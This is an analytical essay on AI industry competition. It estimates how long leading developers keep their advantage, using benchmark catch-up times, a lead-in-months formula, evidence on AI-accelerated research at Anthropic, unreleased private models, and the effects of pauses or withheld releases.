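The accusers have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, and outsiders have not seen its account data. The claim of large-scale collection is still plausible, because Anthropic gave specific numbers and more than one developer reported it. Nobody has published the test needed to measure how much the collected text improved the Chinese models, which would be to train the same model with and without it.

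### Are fine-tuning advances easier to copy?

GPT-4 and o1 are the best cases to compare because GPT-4's advantage came largely from a bigger base model, while o1's came mainly from reinforcement learning for reasoning, probably on a base that OpenAI already had. In the table, a model counts as a match if it scores higher on Epoch's index or falls less than one point short. For o1, the catch-up time starts with the preview version of September 2024, but the score to match is that of the full version released in December.

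| | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 14 March 2023 | 12 September 2024 |
| Score to match | About 126 | 142.7 |
| Closed rival | Claude 3 Opus, about 12 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), about 5 months |
| Open-weight model | Llama 3.1 405B (about 129), 16 months | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2), 8.5 months |

On this test, rivals took about half as long to match o1 as to match GPT-4, but other tests give different times. The WeirdML team credits the original DeepSeek-R1 with the first matches to o1-preview, several of whose thresholds it crossed after only 4.3 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML itself. The time to match GPT-4 also depends on the version. Epoch scores the June 2023 version at only 121.8, which the open model Mixtral 8x22B had almost reached by April 2024.

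The comparison fits the idea that fine-tuning is easier to copy, but DeepSeek could begin reinforcement learning at once because it already had a good base model. That model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks for early models, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. A rival without a comparable base would have had to pretrain one first, as GPT-4's followers did.

Catching up may also have become easier between 2023 and 2025, as more companies had the chips and staff. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o's release, which is close to how long open models took to match o1 on SemiAnalysis's tests. GPT-4o was an easier target, because OpenAI had built it to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than much more capable. More recently, Microsoft matched the loss of GPT-5.6's base about three months after GPT-5.6 came out, though it had a licence to OpenAI's technology.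 A rival with enough chips and access to the right methods can evidently also match a base model quickly.

Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, gave Fast Company Middle East a related explanation for the short lag of open models: much of the progress now comes after a model's release, from further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. If he is right, a return to larger base models should lengthen the lag again, at least for followers with few chips.

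The first results are compatible with that but don't prove it. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that the lag it measured, four to seven months, can't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 twelve weeks after OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, which has a new and probably larger base. Kimi K3's estimated score was still about three points lower than GPT-5.5's.

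## Forecasting the leading developer's advantage

To forecast how long a leader will stay ahead, we need to know how far ahead it is and how fast its nearest follower is improving:

lead in months = 12 × gap in points / follower's points per year

The gap is the difference between the two companies' best scores on an index such as Epoch's. It changes whenever either company releases a better model:

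gap later = gap now + leader's gains − follower's gains

A new base model usually raises the leader's score in one step. The follower closes the gap gradually by fine-tuning its current base model, and in steps when it finishes new ones.

### A worked example from September 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, its nearest rival at 165, and OpenAI's best model from April, GPT-5.5 Pro, at 162.

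| Quantity | Where the value comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the nearest rival | Best scores in Epoch's September figures | 167 − 165 = 2 points |
| Leader's latest step | Its best score minus its own earlier one | 167 − 162 = 5 points |
| Follower's rate | Epoch's trend for the best models since late 2024 | About 14 points a year |
| Part of that rate from fine-tuning and inference compute | The rough estimate from the loss record | About 7 points a year |

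OpenAI's lead over its rival was 12 × 2 / 14, or 1.7 months. At the trend rate, the step from GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's April model, to Astra would take 12 × 5 / 14, or 4.3 months, so a rival level with GPT-5.5 Pro in September would have needed until about January to reach Astra. OpenAI took a little over four months to make that step, so it was improving at about the trend rate.

The follower's rate of improvement is an average over uneven progress. A follower gaining 7 points a year from fine-tuning and inference compute alone would need 3.4 months to close a 2-point gap. A new base model that added 5 points would close it on the day of release. How long a lead lasts therefore depends heavily on when the follower's next base model is ready, which outsiders rarely know.

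Adding 1.7 months to Astra's release date of 3 September gives 25 October as the predicted date for Anthropic to take first place. Anthropic did so two weeks later, on 9 November. That is a good result for such a simple formula, but the formula did not predict the size of Anthropic's lead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, compared with Epoch's revised figure of 169 for Astra.

### How errors and dates change the answer

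If each score could be off by two points in either direction, which is typical of Epoch's 90 percent intervals, and the errors are independent, the gap between two models could be off by about 2.8 points. OpenAI could then have been anywhere from three weeks behind its rival to four months ahead in September. The improvement over its April model would be worth between two and seven months.

The follower's rate of improvement is also uncertain. If it gains 10 points a year, the September lead lasts 2.4 months, and if it gains 20, the lead lasts 1.2 months. Epoch AI fits its trends in four ways because the slope depends on which models are included. One fit uses only models that beat every earlier model, and another uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A trend fitted to record-setting models describes the frontier, so it may overstate the rate of a follower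 that seldom sets records and understate the rate of one that is catching up.

The measured lead depends even more on the date chosen. On 3 September OpenAI was 1.7 months ahead. On 9 November it was 5 points behind Anthropic, or 4.3 months at the same rate. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz describes as about level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. Neither company's research can have changed that much in eleven weeks.

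Such swings have become more common because releases are closer together. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. A gap measured on launch day usually favours the company that has just launched, so an average over several months is a better basis for a forecast.

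A different index can show a different leader, or none. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Astra only tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, so OpenAI's lead there was zero months. But Astra completed the tasks at about 40 percent of Fable's cost, an advantage for OpenAI that a formula based on scores leaves out.

### If the advantage comes from compute for base models

If pretraining compute becomes decisive again, there are two good reasons to expect longer leads. A company can't copy a data centre by reading a paper, and a better base model gains more from the same reinforcement learning. In 2025 Epoch AI pointed out that companies had kept building data centres while the compute used for the best models grew slowly. The companies with the most chips could therefore quickly make their next training runs much larger.

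Claude Mythos Preview may be an example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that it represents more than eight months of progress in two, and considers larger training runs a likely cause. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, but kept the details secret. By this estimate, a rival that had been level with Anthropic would suddenly have been six months behind. Yet three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model at about the same level on general sale. OpenAI had released a new base model in the meantime.

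The index also gives reasons to doubt that compute alone can keep a company far ahead. Ten times the pretraining compute added 5 points for the largest Llama models and 15 points for small models. A rival improving at the trend rate would gain 5 points in about four months and 15 points in 13 months. Microsoft's MAI-2 matched the loss of GPT-5.6's base with perhaps twice the operations of GPT-4, which suggests that efficient methods can also replace a lot of compute.

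But a rival with few chips will probably improve more slowly than the trend. If it improves by 7 points a year, the same tenfold advantage lasts between 9 and 26 months. A return to very large training runs could therefore push smaller developers much further behind without settling the ranking of the top developers.

If compute is lengthening the lead, followers should take longer to match the leader's loss with each new generation of base models. To check this, several developers would have to report losses on the same text. Until they do, the best substitute is to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up after each large pretraining run.

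### If the advantage comes from fine-tuning methods

A developer can keep a training method secret while selling the model. Anthropic evidently thinks this is worth doing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that explaining what drives the company's recent speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". OpenAI reports that it strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2. A rival that learns the method still needs good training problems, reliable ways to check the answers, and enough chips to run thousands of attempts at each stage.

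Rivals have so far caught up with the leading developer, and they matched o1 in about half the time they had needed for GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out which advances mattered, reproduce them and close the gap. To keep its lead, a developer therefore has to keep inventing new methods.

Those new methods may also become harder to find. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument and adds that, if longer answers have driven most of the recent gains, progress will soon return to its pre-2024 pace.

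A slowdown of that kind would lengthen the lead in months even if the gap in points stayed the same. A 2-point gap is a lead of 1.7 months when progress runs at 14 points a year, but three months on Epoch's earlier trend of about 8 points a year. A forecaster should therefore report the gap in points as well.

If a developer made a large gain on an unchanged base model, and rivals with comparable base models still hadn't matched it after, say, nine months, that would be evidence of a lasting advantage in methods. A closed rival matched o1 in about five months.

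### If AI speeds up its developer's research

A large advantage could grow if the company with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. Suppose the leader starts 2 points ahead and improves by 28 points a year, while its follower improves by 14. After six months the gap is 9 points, and the follower needs almost eight months to reach the leader's current level. After a year the gap is 16 points, or nearly 14 months of progress for the follower.

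The burst of pretraining advances that Pachocki considers possible from 2027 could have the largest effect on the leading developer's advantage. He argues that deep learning has "a long history of simple insights being missed for years", which AI might now find quickly. He cites mathematics as a precedent, but notes that deep learning depends more on experiments. Mathematics is easier in this respect because a model can often check a proof by reasoning alone, while researchers have to test a new training method on chips.

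The best evidence of a present effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent over eleven weeks at the company, studied its internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but calls this figure very uncertain.

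The estimate could easily be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Mowshowitz suggests that part of the change may come from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI and paying more attention to the skills the index measures. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices. Outsiders can't determine whether the estimate is too high, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

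Reports of faster individual work are even harder to turn into a rate of progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Anthropic also says its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argues that if this code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents have at least doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier assessment, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

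The difference arises because engineering is only part of a project, which also involves choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish. If engineering takes a third of the project's time and becomes 1.6 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.14 times as fast.

Faster research also doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose each improvement of a given size takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the latest model makes research 1.3 times as fast as its predecessor did, the next improvement takes about 15 percent longer than the last, and progress slows. If it makes research 1.8 times as fast, the next improvement takes about 17 percent less time, and progress speeds up without any extra staff or chips. A single estimate of a twofold acceleration fits either case, since it doesn't show how the speed-up changes from one model to the next.

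Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in work listed in METR's *Notes*, modelled whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. METR's assessment of Anthropic does not conclude that it has. The investigators saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, and they think there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times, and staff told them that AI was still mostly assisting researchers rather than making advances on its own. Mowshowitz is less cautious and says a naive extrapolation puts fully automated research less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

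Even self-sustaining feedback would lengthen the lead only if rivals lacked it. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's public models help engineers more than OpenAI's internal ones do, in which case Anthropic's customers could be getting a larger speed-up than OpenAI. If every company progressed twice as fast, a 2-point gap would last less than a month, so research automation would shorten leads.

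To tell whether one company is benefiting more than the others, we would have to compare the companies' rates of improvement on the same index over several releases, preferably including internal models. METR's report can't provide this comparison because it covers only Anthropic.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Earlier forecasters were generally better at predicting that AI would keep improving than at predicting why. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI progress by "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). He assumed that training compute and better algorithms would each add about half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute, which would therefore grow about tenfold a year. He allowed separately for "unhobbling", his term for changes such as reasoning and tool use that let a model use more of its ability.

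Growth of tenfold a year from GPT-4's release to GPT-6.2's would be an increase of almost 5,000 times. OpenAI's losses imply an increase of only about 20 to 270 times, depending on the assumed floor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Aschenbrenner because OpenAI used much of its progress to make models cheaper. He was right that unhobbling would matter a great deal, and it probably contributed more than base models did until the end of 2025. He also thought it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The models described in METR's 2026 interviews fall short of that, but the date has not passed.

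Many people expected GPT-5 to use about 100 times GPT-4's compute. The model released as GPT-5 did not, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to make GPT-5, so they were partly right about OpenAI's intentions. Someone forecasting from compute alone would have expected too little from GPT-5, because reasoning training more than made up for its smaller training run.

In late 2024 the opposite view became popular, that pretraining had hit a wall. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who had left the company, said at NeurIPS that December that pretraining as we know it would end, because the supply of text was not growing as fast as compute. People who held this view were right that the gains from pretraining had become less visible in products. OpenAI's loss record partly supports them, since most of the base models it released before 2026 were hardly better than GPT-4's. The sharp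 fall in loss in 2026 is strong evidence against a permanent limit.

They were also wrong if they meant that AI progress as a whole was stalling. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates the start of its faster trend to early 2024, when people were already saying that AI had hit a wall. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, he thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic suggests that both were too cautious, although the lowest of METR's alternative estimates would fit their views.

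Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would bring a return to larger training runs has done best so far, though OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures needed to confirm it. The lower base-model loss is not enough to show that the training run was larger, because better methods could have produced some or all of the reduction.

### How far private models may be ahead

Pachocki's plot includes an unreleased OpenAI base model with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2. Reducing loss by that 0.029 takes about 2.2 months at the rate METR fitted to OpenAI's releases in 2026, and would have taken 16 months at the slower rate before February 2026.

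With the two loss floors used earlier, the difference is equivalent to a two- to sevenfold increase in effective compute. If a tenfold increase adds 5 points to Epoch's index, the unreleased base model adds about 2 to 4 points, or roughly one and a half to four months at the trend rate. If a tenfold increase adds 15 points, the range is about 4 to 11 months, but the 15-point estimate comes from small models and is probably too high for the frontier.

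So OpenAI's private base models may be only a few months ahead of its public ones, although the evidence is weak. The plot doesn't show when the model finished training, and OpenAI may have left out other unreleased models. The company may also still have to turn the plotted model into a product, but it could already be using it for research, where cost matters less and a few researchers can put up with an unfinished model.

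Pachocki expects further new abilities at 0.70. If the 0.732 model was new when he published the plot, and progress continues at the 2026 rate, an internal model would reach 0.70 in early February 2027, about two months before a released one. Outsiders who tested only public products would learn of the new abilities after the company did.

Anthropic has private models too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 was therefore still unreleased at least three months after its training ended. Comparing OpenAI's 0.732 model with Anthropic's public products would exaggerate OpenAI's lead, since both companies have better models that they haven't released.

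Leaving out unreleased models can also hide a change in the rate of progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 partly because it included newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. KSL reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public account understated the acceleration.

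### Pauses and withheld releases

A company that withholds a finished model can lose its measured lead while still having the better model. Suppose OpenAI is 2 points ahead and has a finished model that is 3 points better than its public one. If it withholds the model for three months, a rival improving at 14 points a year gains 3.5 points. OpenAI is then 1.5 points behind on the public index, although its private model is still 1.5 points ahead. When OpenAI releases that model, the jump will look like sudden progress even though the work was finished months earlier.

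Withholding a model can also protect a real lead, because it prevents distillation and keeps rivals' engineers from using the model to speed up their own work. But the developer gives up revenue and some information about how the model performs for ordinary users.

A leader that pauses training alone would lose more of its lead. If OpenAI stopped all improvement for two months and its rivals did not, they would gain about 2.3 points on it, enough to erase its September lead. If everyone stopped for the same two months, the gap in points would stay the same, but the follower would reach the leader's present level two months later than it otherwise would. A shared pause therefore lengthens existing leads measured in time, which gives followers a reason to object.

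A developer's public support for slowing down is weak evidence of an actual pause. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. According to Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's share sale documents, the company told investors that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". During the same weeks, METR measured a doubled rate of progress at the company.

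Unlike a pause, which would stop every company on the same date, the common limit that Pachocki proposes would stop each company when it reached the limit. Suppose the limit were a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code. If OpenAI reached it in February 2027 and Microsoft improved at the same rate from its loss of 0.819 in September 2026, Microsoft would reach it in about July. By then OpenAI would have waited five months and lost its lead in base models. It could have spent those months on reinforcement learning, though, unless the companies had also agreed to limit what their finished products can do.
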